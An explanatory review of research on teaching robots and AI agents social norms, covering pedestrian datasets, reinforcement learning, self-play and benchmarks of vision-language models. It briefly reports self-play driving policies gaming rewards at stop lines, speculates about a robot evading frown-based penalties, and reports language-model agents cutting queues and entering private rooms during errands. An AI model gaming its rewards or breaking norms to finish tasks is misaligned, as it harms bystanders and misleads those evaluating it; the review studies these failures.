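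If 80% of people pass on the right, a planner that always picks the path its model scores highest turns that habit into a fixed rule. This is probably an improvement here, because people can predict a robot that always goes right. It does harm if the other 20% had a good reason to go left. The model treats their choice as random unless one of its features captures the reason.

*Multiagent-based Participatory Urban Simulation through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an experiment in which a robot learned from a person's demonstrations whether to pass between two people in a room. If the two faced each other, they were probably talking and the robot should go around. If they looked away, it could take the shortest path between them. Software that recorded only where people stood, and not which way they faced, would have averaged the two cases.

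Neural networks can combine such features in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. Fahad, Chen and Guo used one in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate* to learn a reward function from a large public dataset of pedestrians. But a neural network can't learn that gaze matters if the data don't record which way people were looking.

### Early robots that learned from pedestrians

In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) taught a robotic wheelchair from two small sets of recordings. For the first, four people spent an hour walking between numbered spots in a room of about 11 by 8 metres. They had to memorise newspaper articles at each spot, which kept their minds off their walking. The second set was 12 minutes of people at a hotel entrance.

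The model represents the choice between left and right separately from the shape of the path. It can learn a preference for one side and how strongly people avoid walking through a group, if something else has identified the group. The wheelchair followed the most probable path because sampling random paths took too long while the wheelchair was moving.

Ten people then watched animations and judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, compared with 68% of the learned model's paths and 35% of the social force model's. They also judged 40% of the paths from the method's predecessor, presented in *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012), to be human. The learned model's paths therefore looked natural from above, but a rude person's path would also look human in this test.

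In a simulated hallway, the learned planner got past two recorded pedestrians without ever stopping, and its closest approach to them averaged 34 centimetres. An ordinary planner with a safety margin of 80 centimetres stood still 60% of the time. The test favoured the learned planner, which assumes that people will cooperate. The two pedestrians had made room for a real third person when the researchers recorded them, so there was always a gap.

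In *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, Johnson and Kuipers (2018) used a simpler method on another robotic wheelchair. It divided the width of a corridor into strips and counted how often pedestrians walked in each, taking oncoming pedestrians into account. The wheelchair then favored the strips where people walked most often. Because it measured positions relative to the walls, it could apply the same counts in a new building. On the University of Michigan's campus, it learned to keep right.

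### The recordings

Researchers have two kinds of recordings to learn from. Some datasets track pedestrians, and others contain what a robot's sensors registered while a person steered it. The following sizes come from Marpally and colleagues, whose 2026 dataset ACME has both kinds:

| Dataset | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | Pedestrians | 25 minutes, 650 paths |
| UCY | Pedestrians | 16.5 minutes, 786 paths |
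| TBD | Pedestrians at one site | 10.4 hours, 10,300 paths |
| SCAND | Steered robots | About a quarter of ACME's robot data |
| MuSoHu | People walking, as a model for robots | About 21 hours |
| ACME | Steered robots | 29.35 hours |
| ACME | Pedestrians | 43.5 hours, 72,100 paths |

Many researchers still test their predictions mainly on ETH and UCY, which together last less than an hour. Pedestrian datasets also record people's positions but not the commands that would make a robot move the same way. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm that learned from positions alone and did better than related methods with less training.

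ACME's eight sites are three American universities (Carnegie Mellon, Michigan and George Mason), the universities of Singapore, Bonn and Extremadura, and Keio University and the Miraikan science museum in Japan. Pedestrians there mostly passed one another on the side usual in their country. The tendency was strong in the United States and Germany but weaker in Singapore and at Miraikan, especially in narrow corridors. A robot trained only in Michigan would probably start many encounters in Singapore on the wrong side.

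Marpally and colleagues also tested how well existing models predicted people's movement in the new dataset, ACME. Five models trained on the older ETH and UCY datasets received 3.2 seconds of each person's movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. Each model made 20 predictions, and only the best one counted. The newest model, MoFlow, predicted people's final position with an average error of 0.41 metres on the older datasets and 0.59 metres on ACME. Many people in ACME are standing still, which makes them easy to predict and lowers the average. For people who were moving, the error was 1.06 metres, enough to place a pedestrian on the wrong side of a robot.

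These results don't show that etiquette fails to transfer between countries. A navigation model called ViNT, trained partly on SCAND, ended up 0.46 metres from where the human operator had driven on that dataset, compared with 0.85 metres on ACME and 0.83 metres on MuSoHu, both new to it. Unfamiliar data of any kind could therefore explain the larger errors. Testing for culture would mean training a model in one country and trying it in another, such as Singapore and Germany, which Marpally and colleagues did not do. Even that test would not isolate culture, because each team used its own robot and museum visitors walk slowly to look at the exhibits.

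### Examples with labels

You can't tell from a recording which norm a walker was following. Someone who swings wide around two people may want more distance, or may have noticed that they are together. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating its own labeled examples. Its planner has four settings, each running from −1 to +1, for how much distance to keep, which side to pass on, how readily to yield and how much to respect groups.

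A conventional program makes the examples by sampling many paths through a scene and keeping several with low social costs. It changes only one setting at a time, so each example has a label for that setting alone. A *diffusion model* then learns to imitate the examples. During training, the software adds random noise to a path, and the model's network learns to predict the noise. To plan, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until a path remains.

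The network also predicts each path with and without a given setting. The difference between the two predictions shows which way the setting shifts the path, and the planner exaggerates that difference. The planner can add up the differences for several settings, even though no training example combined them. A final step adjusts the path to the motors' limits and people's likely positions, or stops the robot if that fails.

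In 500 simulated scenes, such as corridors and crossings, each setting changed the behaviour it was meant to change:

| Setting | Measure | At −1 | At 0 | At +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Average distance to the nearest person | 2.27 m | 2.38 m | 3.28 m |
| Passing side | Bias, from −1 (left) to +1 (right) | −0.71 | +0.07 | +0.76 |
| Yielding | Time spent cutting across someone's path | 3.00% | 2.31% | 0.58% |
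| Groups | Time spent between two people walking together | 20.00% | 17.97% | 7.54% |

Combinations of settings worked less well when the settings conflicted. A robot told to respect groups but also to pass people closely spent 17.23% of its time between companions, only slightly less than with neutral settings. The simulated pedestrians never reacted to the robot. Schaible and colleagues repeated some of the styles on a real robot, but describe these runs as demonstrations and give no success rate.

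SoGuDiff only partly solves the problem of missing labels, because the program that generated the examples already contained the norms, as penalties that the researchers had written. Eirale and colleagues mention an earlier robot that learned by imitation from crowds simulated with the social force model, so it had a similar limitation. Such a robot can learn to apply known rules quickly and flexibly, but it won't discover a rule that its makers didn't know. Schaible and colleagues suggest that people could label real recordings instead. Someone would still have to choose the settings for each place.

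### What people do and what they ought to do

Johnson and Kuipers had their wheelchair treat any bias in where people walked as a social norm. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, explain why this can go wrong. In a café, putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, while lining up to order is a norm, but a camera would record both as common habits.

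The opposite error is worse. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to the crosswalks around St. Paul, where only 32% of drivers initially stopped, would score stopping ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75 points lower than driving on, if the two were otherwise equal. A car that always chose the higher-scoring option would then never stop for a pedestrian.

The method can also take into account what people give up to follow a rule. Suppose 80% of passengers let others off a train before boarding, and other data show that they lose 3 points by waiting. Pushing in must then carry a penalty of 3 + 1.39 = 4.39 points, or fewer people would wait. This estimate is more informative than the 80% alone, but it still measures only how much people want something, and people also give things up for reasons unrelated to etiquette, as when they pay for milk.

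In a conceptual analysis, Malle and colleagues argue that a robot usually can't learn a norm by observation alone. It should also ask people, as travellers do in a foreign country, and notice how strongly they react to violations. In the team's preliminary research, people largely agreed on how to rank phrases of disapproval from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", so a machine could use such phrases to estimate how serious a rule is. A robot that learned this way would need to hear and understand complaints.

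A more practical remedy is to have people steer the robot. ACME's operators had to choose a path that people would expect a robot to take, so their recordings reflect a judgement about what a robot ought to do. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020) let bystanders make that judgement by pushing against the robot's touch-sensitive shell to show how they wanted it to pass. But each push shows only what one person wants, and many people would have to push the same way before it counted as a shared expectation.

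A robot that copies only part of a good demonstration can learn the wrong behavior. At Miraikan and Keio, the operators sometimes cut between people who were interacting, which they considered reasonable in a dense crowd, and said "Excuse me". A policy that learned only the path would cut through silently. ACME records when operators spoke at four of its sites, so a policy could also learn to apologize.

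### Exceptions and violations are rare

Training usually minimises the average error, which makes rare cases easy to ignore. If one encounter in 50 involves a frail person whom everyone lets go first, a policy that never makes this exception is still right 98% of the time.

More footage of ordinary sidewalks adds few such cases. Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday places, and 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one of the places. A dataset therefore has to cover many kinds of places, with enough examples of each. In ACME, 328 of 11,883 scenario labels, or just under 3%, mark a robot crossing a line of waiting people, and the dataset has no label for joining the end of a line.

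Researchers can look for rare cases deliberately, as the ACME teams did with crowds and blind corners, or generate them, as Eirale and colleagues did with queues. Either way, someone has to think of the case first. Violations are harder to collect, because operators who steer a robot politely never provoke anyone, so their recordings contain no angry reactions to learn from.

### Small errors add up

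A policy trained by imitation learns from situations its demonstrators got into. Suppose it makes a noticeable mistake in 1% of its decisions and decides five times a second. Over 20 seconds, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The mistake may leave the robot close to a stranger's back, where no careful operator ever drove. The policy has no example to copy there, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong too.

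Conventional software can catch some of these errors. When Schaible and colleagues removed the final step that corrects each path, successful runs fell from 96% to 70%. In most of the failed runs, the robot ran out of time. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the planned path and what the robot could do, so the result is better evidence about errors in movement than about errors in manners.

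Inverse reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because the planner can score paths from wherever the robot ends up. In one test, Kretzschmar and colleagues' wheelchair predicted that a pedestrian would pass an obstacle on one side, but the pedestrian insisted on the other. The wheelchair recalculated, gave way and took the free side. This was a single demonstration, and the inferred scores can also be wrong in situations unlike any in the recordings.

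### People act differently around a robot

Recordings of pedestrians show how people treat one another, but many people make way for a robot or stop to stare at it. A robot that expects people to cooperate with it as they do with each other may misjudge them.

Recording real encounters with robots is the obvious remedy, and ACME's operators stayed as far away as they safely could so that their robots would seem to drive themselves. But at three of the eight sites, which supplied about 10.4 of the 29.35 hours, the robot was a suitcase that a person held by the handle. Marpally and colleagues found that pedestrians at Miraikan and Keio responded mainly to that person. The robot's shape matters too. Operators in Singapore had their 40-centimetre-tall robot announce itself in a wider range of situations than operators in Spain did with their 1.33-metre-tall one, probably because people overlooked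 the shorter robot more easily.

A robot can also change the behaviour it is learning from. When Johnson and Kuipers' wheelchair kept right, the pedestrians around it kept right more consistently, perhaps because they could tell where it was going. This helps everyone if the robot has learned a useful convention. It is a problem where people step aside for robots that hold their course, as in Seoul, because a policy that imitates recordings of these encounters will learn to hold its course too.

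The cost function can counteract this if it includes the encounter's effects on bystanders. Kretzschmar and colleagues add up travel time and changes of speed for everyone involved, so their function penalizes a path that makes a pedestrian slow down, even if the robot loses no time. The weights still come from observing people walking among people. Engineers who think a robot should give way more than a person does have to increase the weight on bystanders themselves.

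## Can a machine learn etiquette by trial and error or by being corrected?

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning lets a machine make its own mistakes, usually in a simulator, and practise recovering from them. The machine may also find solutions that nobody demonstrated. However, it learns only the manners that the reward covers, and if it practises with copies of itself, they may develop customs that real pedestrians don't share.

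### A penalty for passing on the wrong side

Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained up to four simulated robots at a time to get past one another. Each robot had data on the others' positions, velocities and sizes, but not their destinations. It earned a reward for reaching its goal, worth less the longer it took, and lost points for colliding with another robot or coming within 20 centimetres of one. A neural network learned to estimate how much reward each situation would lead to, and the robot chose the velocity with the highest estimated reward.

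Chen and colleagues argue that it is hard to specify exactly how a polite walker moves but easy to say what one doesn't do. To teach robots to keep right, they added a penalty that applied whenever an oncoming robot was 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right. A robot could avoid the penalty by moving over early, so that the other passed on its left. They used similar penalty zones for overtaking and crossing paths, and mirrored the zones to teach left-hand rules.

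In 200 random test cases with two robots, these shares of the trips followed right-hand rules, which include overtaking on the left:

| Added penalty | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| For breaking right-hand rules | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| For breaking left-hand rules | 2% | 15% | 14% |

Without the penalty, the robots still came to prefer one side, but they mixed two systems by passing on the right and usually overtaking on the right too. Robots with the penalty sometimes broke the rule when following it would have meant a long detour. The rules added little time: robots with the penalty arrived about 0.3 seconds later than if they had driven straight to their goals, compared with 0.27 seconds for those without it. In tests with four robots, the share that passed on the right fell from 98% to 88%.

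Chen and colleagues then tested the right-hand policy on a real robot in a busy university building. The robot drove to ten random goals, more than 50 metres apart on average, at a nominal walking pace of 1.2 metres per second. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, which implies at least 70 close approaches. These people were students and tourists, not members of the team. The safety driver never had to intervene. The robot "generally respected social norms", but the researchers did not report how often it passed on the right or ask the pedestrians what they thought.

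Later researchers have developed this approach. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of deep reinforcement learning methods, cites work on networks that use *attention*, a way of giving some people in a crowd more weight than others. Attention could help with the crowds that were harder for Chen's robots, but someone must still define what counts as rude. Chen and colleagues had to know the passing rule before they could penalise breaking it, just as an engineer had to define cutting in for the robot that learned to find the back of a queue.

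### When the practice partners are copies

All of Chen's simulated robots used the same policy. Training a policy against copies of itself is called *self-play*, and it has produced programs that beat human champions at Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play that fully converges yields a strategy no opponent can exploit. This guarantee doesn't extend to games where the players have to coordinate.

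Suppose two copies of a machine meet while walking, and each gets 1 point if both keep right or both keep left, and nothing otherwise. If the copies keep right with probability p, keeping right scores p on average and keeping left scores 1 − p. When p is 0.51, keeping right scores slightly more, so training strengthens it until every copy keeps right. When p is 0.49, they all end up keeping left. The random values at the start of training can therefore decide which side the copies keep to, and the final score is a perfect 1 either way.

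An engineer who looked only at that score wouldn't notice that the robot had learned the wrong side. Among walkers like those in Beijing, a robot that always kept left would be in the way of 69% of the people it met, compared with 31% if it always kept right.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained simulated drivers in a traffic game. Ten drivers on a grid earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting one another. The researchers had to phase in the collision penalty because otherwise the drivers learned never to move. Across 20 separate training runs, some groups settled on driving on the left and others on the right. A driver scored much worse when moved to a group with the opposite convention.

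Their remedy is to add a few observations of the group that the machine will join. Training then maximises

game reward + λ × fit to the observed actions,

where λ sets how much the observations count. Twenty observed actions, two from each driver, were enough to steer training to the right convention. Imitation alone failed with so little data, because twenty actions can't teach anyone to drive. They only have to tip the balance between two ways of driving that self-play can work out in full. In the passing game, a few examples of people keeping right could raise p from 0.45 to 0.55, and training would do the rest.

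Self-play may also miss a convention that would be better for everyone. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, players could collect plants for 1 point apiece or catch a stag with a partner, which earned each of them 5 points. Hunting alone earned nothing, so players trained by ordinary self-play gave up on hunting and never learned to do it together. When training also included a moderate number of observations of hunters, they often did learn to hunt together. Drivers who take turns where two lanes merge face a similar problem, since letting somebody in is worthwhile only if others do the same.

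In these tests, the machine joined a group of other trained programs that followed one convention more consistently than people would. There was also no reason to break the convention in the games, whereas someone in a queue gains by cutting ahead.

### Self-play in traffic

The largest recent self-play experiments are in driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that Gigaflow, a 2025 system, trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. This is almost four times the distance in Waymo's analysis of its driverless cars. Gigaflow's training varied the weight given to different rewards for each simulated road user, so the policy encountered many driving styles even though it drove only among copies of itself.

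*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes this variety as highly effective. The researchers also trained policies without it, using plain self-play for 100 billion steps, and compared how often they caused collisions among copies of themselves and among cars controlled by a simple car-following formula. More training did not close the gap between the two collision rates. A policy can apparently become very good at driving among copies of itself without becoming equally good at driving among other vehicles.

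*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers eventually want to use them in real traffic. Without human driving data, the policies learned to turn from the correct lane almost every time and to get through junctions without collisions in test scenarios. But they ignored stop signs, found improper ways to collect rewards at the stop lines of traffic lights, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate.

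The failure with other cars is especially relevant to etiquette. A copy trained under the same rewards will probably brake when it should, so a policy can rely on that when it drives among copies, but a tired human driver may not brake. Planners take the same risk when they assume that a pedestrian will do half of the avoiding, but in this case no engineer wrote the assumption down.

Engineers can make the behaviour learned through self-play more human-like. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for actions that are likely under a separate model trained on human driving. Another method, human-regularised PPO, uses a small amount of demonstration data directly. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that such imitation keeps a policy from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour.

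How much this matters depends on the norm. Human data can help a machine choose between equally good conventions, such as driving on the left or on the right. Where many drivers break a rule, as at the St. Paul crosswalks, an engineer could add a separate penalty to make the car yield anyway.

Simulated pedestrians raise a similar problem. *SHRED* (2026) points out that pedestrians in Gigaflow used the same vehicle-like motion model as the cars, so they couldn't step sideways. *SHRED* instead gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own ways of moving, goals and rewards, and trains them together without human data. This makes the pedestrians' movement more realistic, but they don't necessarily learn the customs of real pedestrians. If cars and pedestrians learn together that pedestrians always wait, both will do well in training, but a car that relies on this in a real city could hit somebody.

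Some of the driving skill carries over to the real world. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that policies trained to drive from camera images also drove robustly on real-world benchmarks after a small adaptation of the part that processes the images. These benchmarks test how well a car handles a scene, but not whether a family at the kerb would understand what it was doing.

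### How much should the other person count?

A driver who lets somebody merge usually loses a little time, so a model of purely selfish drivers predicts too few courtesies. Psychologists use *social value orientation* to describe how much weight a person gives to another's outcome. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

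At 0°, a driver counts only their own reward, and at 90° only the other's. At 45°, the driver counts both equally, which psychologists call prosocial. At −45°, the driver is competitive and wants to do better than the other. In earlier psychological studies, about half of people were prosocial and about 40% were individualistic, meaning close to 0°.

Suppose a driver can drop back to let another car merge, which costs the driver 2 seconds and saves the other 5. If each second is worth 1 point, dropping back changes the driver's utility by

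−2 cos φ + 5 sin φ.

A driver at 0° would lose 2 points by making room and so doesn't, while a driver at 45° would gain about 2.1 points and does. The two choices are equal when tan φ = 2/5, or φ ≈ 22°, so any driver with an angle between 22° and 90° lets the other car in.

An autonomous car can use this formula in reverse. It predicts how the other driver would move at various angles, compares the predictions with what the driver does, and picks the angle that fits best. If the driver starts to drop back, the estimated angle rises, and the car can plan to merge.

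Schwarting and colleagues tested this on recordings of 92 merges on a highway in Los Angeles. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lane. Modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 5%, and continually estimating each driver's angle brought the reduction to 25%. Much of the gain therefore came from estimating the angle, but because the 25% is for squared error, the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by only about 13%.

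The angle is also a weaker measure of a driver's character than its name suggests. In one merge, the estimate for a driver started as selfish, became more prosocial as the driver dropped back, and returned to selfish once the other car had merged. Schwarting and colleagues found merging drivers more competitive than the others, but even a kind driver has to push in when their lane is about to end.

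Engineers can choose the car's own social value orientation, an angle that sets how much weight it gives to others' rewards relative to its own. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) considers angles from 0° to 90° for a car that meets a pedestrian, so that it will yield when necessary. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises two difficulties. Avoiding a crash benefits both sides, so it is unclear whose reward it should count toward. Human drivers may also learn over time to take advantage of cars that always accommodate them. Some of the drivers who cut in front of robotaxis may already be doing this.

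A driver and a pedestrian can get stuck even when both are considerate. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 people played an on-screen game in which a pedestrian and a car approached the same crossing. Players started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. The first to cross gained another 50. In a collision, the car's player lost 100 points and the pedestrian's player lost 150.

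In the smoothest of the 3,456 rounds, the two players' angles quickly added up to about 90°. A lower sum meant both were pushing ahead, and a higher sum meant both were holding back. In rounds that ended in a collision, the sum stayed below 90°.

Two players' angles can add up to 90° without settling who goes first, because both players may be at 45°. People mostly settled it by advantage, and whoever was closer or faster at the start tended to go first. When Yang and colleagues had a policy play against its own copy, it did worse if it ignored advantage, because the two copies had no basis for taking different roles. Programs trained by reinforcement learning on the game's points alone also coordinated poorly, even though the points already rewarded good coordination. Adding rewards for predictability, complementary angles and respect for advantage helped.

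### Learning from punishment

So far, engineers have supplied every penalty. In public, people penalize each other by glaring, complaining or shouting. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated how a group could teach its members this way in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021). Eight foragers collected berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, a forager earned only 1 point for each further berry. On their own, the foragers never learned to avoid the poisonous kind, because the harm came too long after they ate it.

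In a second version, eating the poisonous berry marked a forager with a change of colour visible to everyone else. Foragers could punish one another with a beam that took 35 points from its target. The punisher lost 20 points for hitting an unmarked forager but gained 15 for hitting a marked one. The foragers first became good at punishing, and then began to avoid the berry.

A third version also made a harmless berry taboo. This pointless rule helped them avoid the poison better, apparently because it gave them more practice in punishing. The group as a whole also earned more, but only in the middle of training.

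The result about delay applies directly to robots. A city might withdraw a delivery company's permit a year after its robots started annoying people, and nobody could trace that decision to a particular turn at a particular doorway. A shout comes within a second or two, which makes it much easier to tell what the robot did wrong.

A machine could also learn from seeing others punished. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built simulated agents that could observe every punishment in their group. Each agent trained a classifier to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and was motivated to punish in line with the group. The agents developed shared norms. A robot that sees people scold a queue-jumper could in principle learn the rule in the same way, without having to jump a queue itself.

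### Learning from compliance

A machine does not always need punishment to learn a rule. If people keep giving something up without an obvious reason, they are probably following a rule. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 10% chance that passengers have to let others off a train before they board. It expects 95% of passengers to wait if the rule exists and 50% to wait if it doesn't. Each passenger who waits therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The robot's confidence is 73% after five passengers wait and almost 99% after ten. If the next passenger pushes in, it falls to 87%.

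Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, used this kind of reasoning in a simulated world with orchards and a river. A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules, such as cleaning the river when it got dirty, and considered 68 possible rules. It assumed that everyone pursued their own interests within the same rules. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, while methods that learn habits from punishment can need millions of steps.

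But the newcomer also came to believe in many rules that didn't exist. On average, it had found 83% of the real rules by the end, but only 32% of the rules it was confident about were real. Some of the errors were overlapping versions of a real rule. Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the other agents kept the river clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving about then was forbidden. As Bicchieri's observation about staring suggests, a lack of violations is weak evidence of a rule unless people had both the opportunity and a reason to break it.

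The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a rule that farmers must pay the cleaners. Farmers had to run after a cleaner to pay and often failed, and the newcomer's confidence in the rule averaged only 40%. A robot could similarly mistake a crowded station, where people can't keep their distance, for a place where nobody minds being touched. Seeing someone apologise would help, because people usually apologise only when they think they have broken a rule.

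### Which reactions can a robot sense, and who is at fault?

*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on old material may keep outdated norms alive. Learning from people's reactions would have an advantage over a fixed set of examples because those reactions reflect current norms. But in Köster and colleagues' simulation, the environment marked every violator, whereas a robot on a sidewalk has to work out from its sensors whether anyone disapproved, and of what.

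Physical and loud reactions are the easiest to detect. A motion sensor can register a kick, and a microphone can pick up a shout or a horn. A camera may show someone jumping back, but one mounted at knee height may miss the person's face. Many people also don't show their disapproval. In Milgram's queues, a single intruder met no objection nearly half of the time, so a robot that treats silence as approval would learn that it can often cut in.

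Even a clear reaction can mislead a robot. The window cleaner in England kicked a delivery robot for being too slow, but a motion sensor would have registered much the same thing if someone had kicked it for fun.

Suppose a robot is rude in 2% of its encounters. People visibly react in 30% of the rude encounters and in 1% of the others, because they dislike robots or are annoyed about something else. Out of 10,000 encounters, 60 reactions follow rudeness and 98 don't, so when somebody reacts, the chance that the robot was at fault is only 38%. A robot that changed its behaviour after every reaction would mostly be changing behaviour that wasn't rude, and it would miss 140 of its 200 rude acts.

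Timing and context can improve these odds. If a person steps back just as the robot moves towards them, the robot is more likely to be the cause than if it has stood still for a minute. Software could also replay the encounter in simulation and check whether the person would have had to step back if the robot had waited. The robot could ask the person, as Malle and colleagues recommend, but the question may annoy a pedestrian in a hurry more than the original offence did.

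Directly penalising a robot for people's reactions is riskier. The policies trained for Tartu learned to collect rewards at stop lines without driving properly, and a robot that loses points whenever its camera detects a frown could learn to pass people from behind, where it can't see their faces. It would also learn little about people who rarely get a chance to complain, such as a wheelchair user who sees a robot on the only ramp and takes another route.

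A safer method is to have the robot choose at random between two acceptable behaviours, such as stopping one metre or two metres behind the last person in a queue, and compare how people react. Reactions that have nothing to do with the distance should then be about equally common at both distances. If 2% of people react at one metre and 1% at two, it takes roughly 2,300 encounters at each distance to detect the difference reliably. A single robot might need months for this, but a large fleet could do it in days. People would still have to decide which distance to use, because the one that draws fewer complaints may also make it unclear whether the robot is in the queue.

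## Do language and vision models know these norms, and can they act on them?

Penalties, recordings and rewards only cover situations that somebody anticipated. A planner based on distance treats a funeral procession as a row of slow obstacles with gaps between them. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, some of which describes how people behave at funerals, in queues and around building sites. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in text, might therefore recognise the procession and answer that a vehicle should not drive through it. In tests, though, these models have often broken a norm while carrying out a task, then followed it after a reminder.

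### Choosing the right action in a scene

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 video clips filmed by people wearing cameras. A model has to choose which of five actions the camera wearer should take next, and which of five reasons best justifies it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Keeping away would be safer than helping but less kind, and the right answer is to get to dry ground first.

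The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the reason right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. It scored 22.1% without the video, so it was using the video to answer. The researchers also reviewed the models' explanations for 100 questions and attributed less than a quarter of the errors to misperceiving the scene and most of the rest to poor judgement about norms. All the annotators were from the United States, so the answers counted as right reflect American judgements.

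A newer model did somewhat better. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 543 of these questions, and the model chose the right action 66.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.9% on the full set. But the 543 questions are probably easier, since GPT-4o scored 56.7% on them and 45.1% on the full set, so the real progress may be small.

Jung and colleagues then replaced the option "none of the above" with something another person in the clip was doing. Gemini's accuracy fell to 32.4%, and it picked the other person's action more than half the time. Using an action from an unrelated video instead had little effect. Their own test has 1,000 questions about photographs. One photograph shows a baseball game from behind home plate, where the umpire stands. The correct action is to judge the pitch, but one model chose to bat.

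GPT-5.4 scored 66.1% on this test, while the only person tested scored 94.5% on a sample of 200 questions. The model was usually correct when the right choice was to watch or wait (94.3%), but only about half the time when it had to act (50.9%). A robot with this weakness might step up to a counter because the customer in front of it has just done so.

Robots also need to know where people are and where they are going. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 crowded scenes from SCAND, the dataset of steered robots. The models received 2.5 seconds of images with the pedestrians numbered, plus a map from above. At least five people answered the questions about each scene, and a model's score is the average share of these people who gave the same answer as the model.

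| | All questions | Positions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's most common answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini (best model) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Even the most common answer scores only 0.74, because people often disagreed. The best model did about as well as a typical participant, but simple rules based on the pedestrians' positions did slightly better. The models are from 2025, so the exact scores are out of date. Still, the result is a reason to use conventional software for the measuring.

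### An ordinary errand with an unstated rule

A model that knows a social norm may still break it when it acts. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests behaviour by giving models errands in a simulated world. In one, the agent has to collect a toy bear from a pickup point where people are already standing in line. It sees the scene from a first-person view and plans with a fixed list of actions, such as walking to an object, speaking to someone or waiting. The agent can reach the goal politely or rudely, and the instruction doesn't mention the norm.

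The 550 scenes cover eleven tasks in five areas: public rules, etiquette, shared resources, privacy and ownership, and social relationships. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted all of them three times. The first time they received only the errand, the second time also a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules" for crossing a road, and the third time the rule itself. The table shows how often they followed the norm:

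| Task | No hint | Reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Crossing a road at the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Letting an older person rest first | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |

Without a hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%, so in almost half of the trials they reached the goal but broke the norm. They reached the goal and followed the norm in 34.5% of trials with the reminder and in 50.6% with the rule.

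The scores for giving way are weak evidence of how the models would behave on a sidewalk. In that task, another person is in the way of a toy the agent has to get, and the agent passes the test if it speaks to them before taking the toy. The test involves no doorway and nobody coming the other way. The queue task is closer to a delivery robot's work, since the agent has to go to the back of the line before it asks for the toy. The models cut in line about nine times out of ten in that task, and about two times out of three even after reading "do not cut in line".

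### Not noticing, not recalling or not acting

An agent that cuts in may not have noticed the queue, may not have recalled that queues have rules, or may have known the rule and failed to act on it. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of hints, which help to tell these failures apart:

| Hint | Norm followed |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a database | 24.5% |
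| Broad reminder | 43.5% |
| Hint written by a small trained model | 50.2% |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% |

Not knowing the norms explains the model's failures least. Giving it five norms retrieved from a collection of more than 150,000 barely helped, though nobody checked whether those five fitted the scene. The broad reminder doubled compliance without stating any rule, so the model must often have known the relevant rule already.

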